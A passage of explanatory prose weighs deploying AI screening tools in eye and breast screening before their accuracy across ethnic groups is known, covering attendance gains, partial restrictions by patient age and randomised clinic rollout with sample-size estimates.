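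The opposing argument is that care is already poor and unequal. At the Johns Hopkins clinics without AI, only about 40% of Black patients had their yearly eye examination in 2021. The clinics with AI had 2,648 Black patients that year, and their examination rate had risen by 12 points, so about 320 more of them were examined than at the earlier rate. Those patients would have missed an examination if the clinics had withheld the system until someone had measured its accuracy precisely in every ethnic group. The smallest groups would wait longest, because collecting enough cases from them takes the most time.

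Both arguments are sound, and which should prevail depends mainly on what patients would get otherwise. Women in British breast screening already have two human readers. If a classifier replaces one of them, attendance stays the same, and if it is less sensitive than that reader in some group, more cancers in that group will be missed unless the other reader or the arbitrators catch them. Waiting does little harm there, unless a shortage of radiologists is already delaying results. For a patient who has had no eye examination for years, a tool with a sensitivity of 75% is much better than nothing, even if its sensitivity would be 85% in other patients.

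A restriction can also apply to part of a service. An eye-screening programme could let MONA filter photographs from younger patients but keep human graders for patients over 75, because the tool passes many of their unreadable photographs as healthy. The older patients would then get the same care as now, but would not benefit from any faster results.

A health service can rarely introduce a screening tool in all its clinics at once, so it could choose the order at random. Clinics still waiting would then provide a fair comparison, and the average patient would not wait any longer for the tool. Detecting a rise in attendance from 45% to 50% in one ethnic group takes about 1,600 patients from that group in clinics with the tool and another 1,600 in clinics without it, or somewhat more if clinics differ a lot. Many city health systems have that many patients. Detecting a five-point loss of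 sensitivity would take about 900 people with the disease in each set of clinics, so measuring that loss still requires stored cases from several places.
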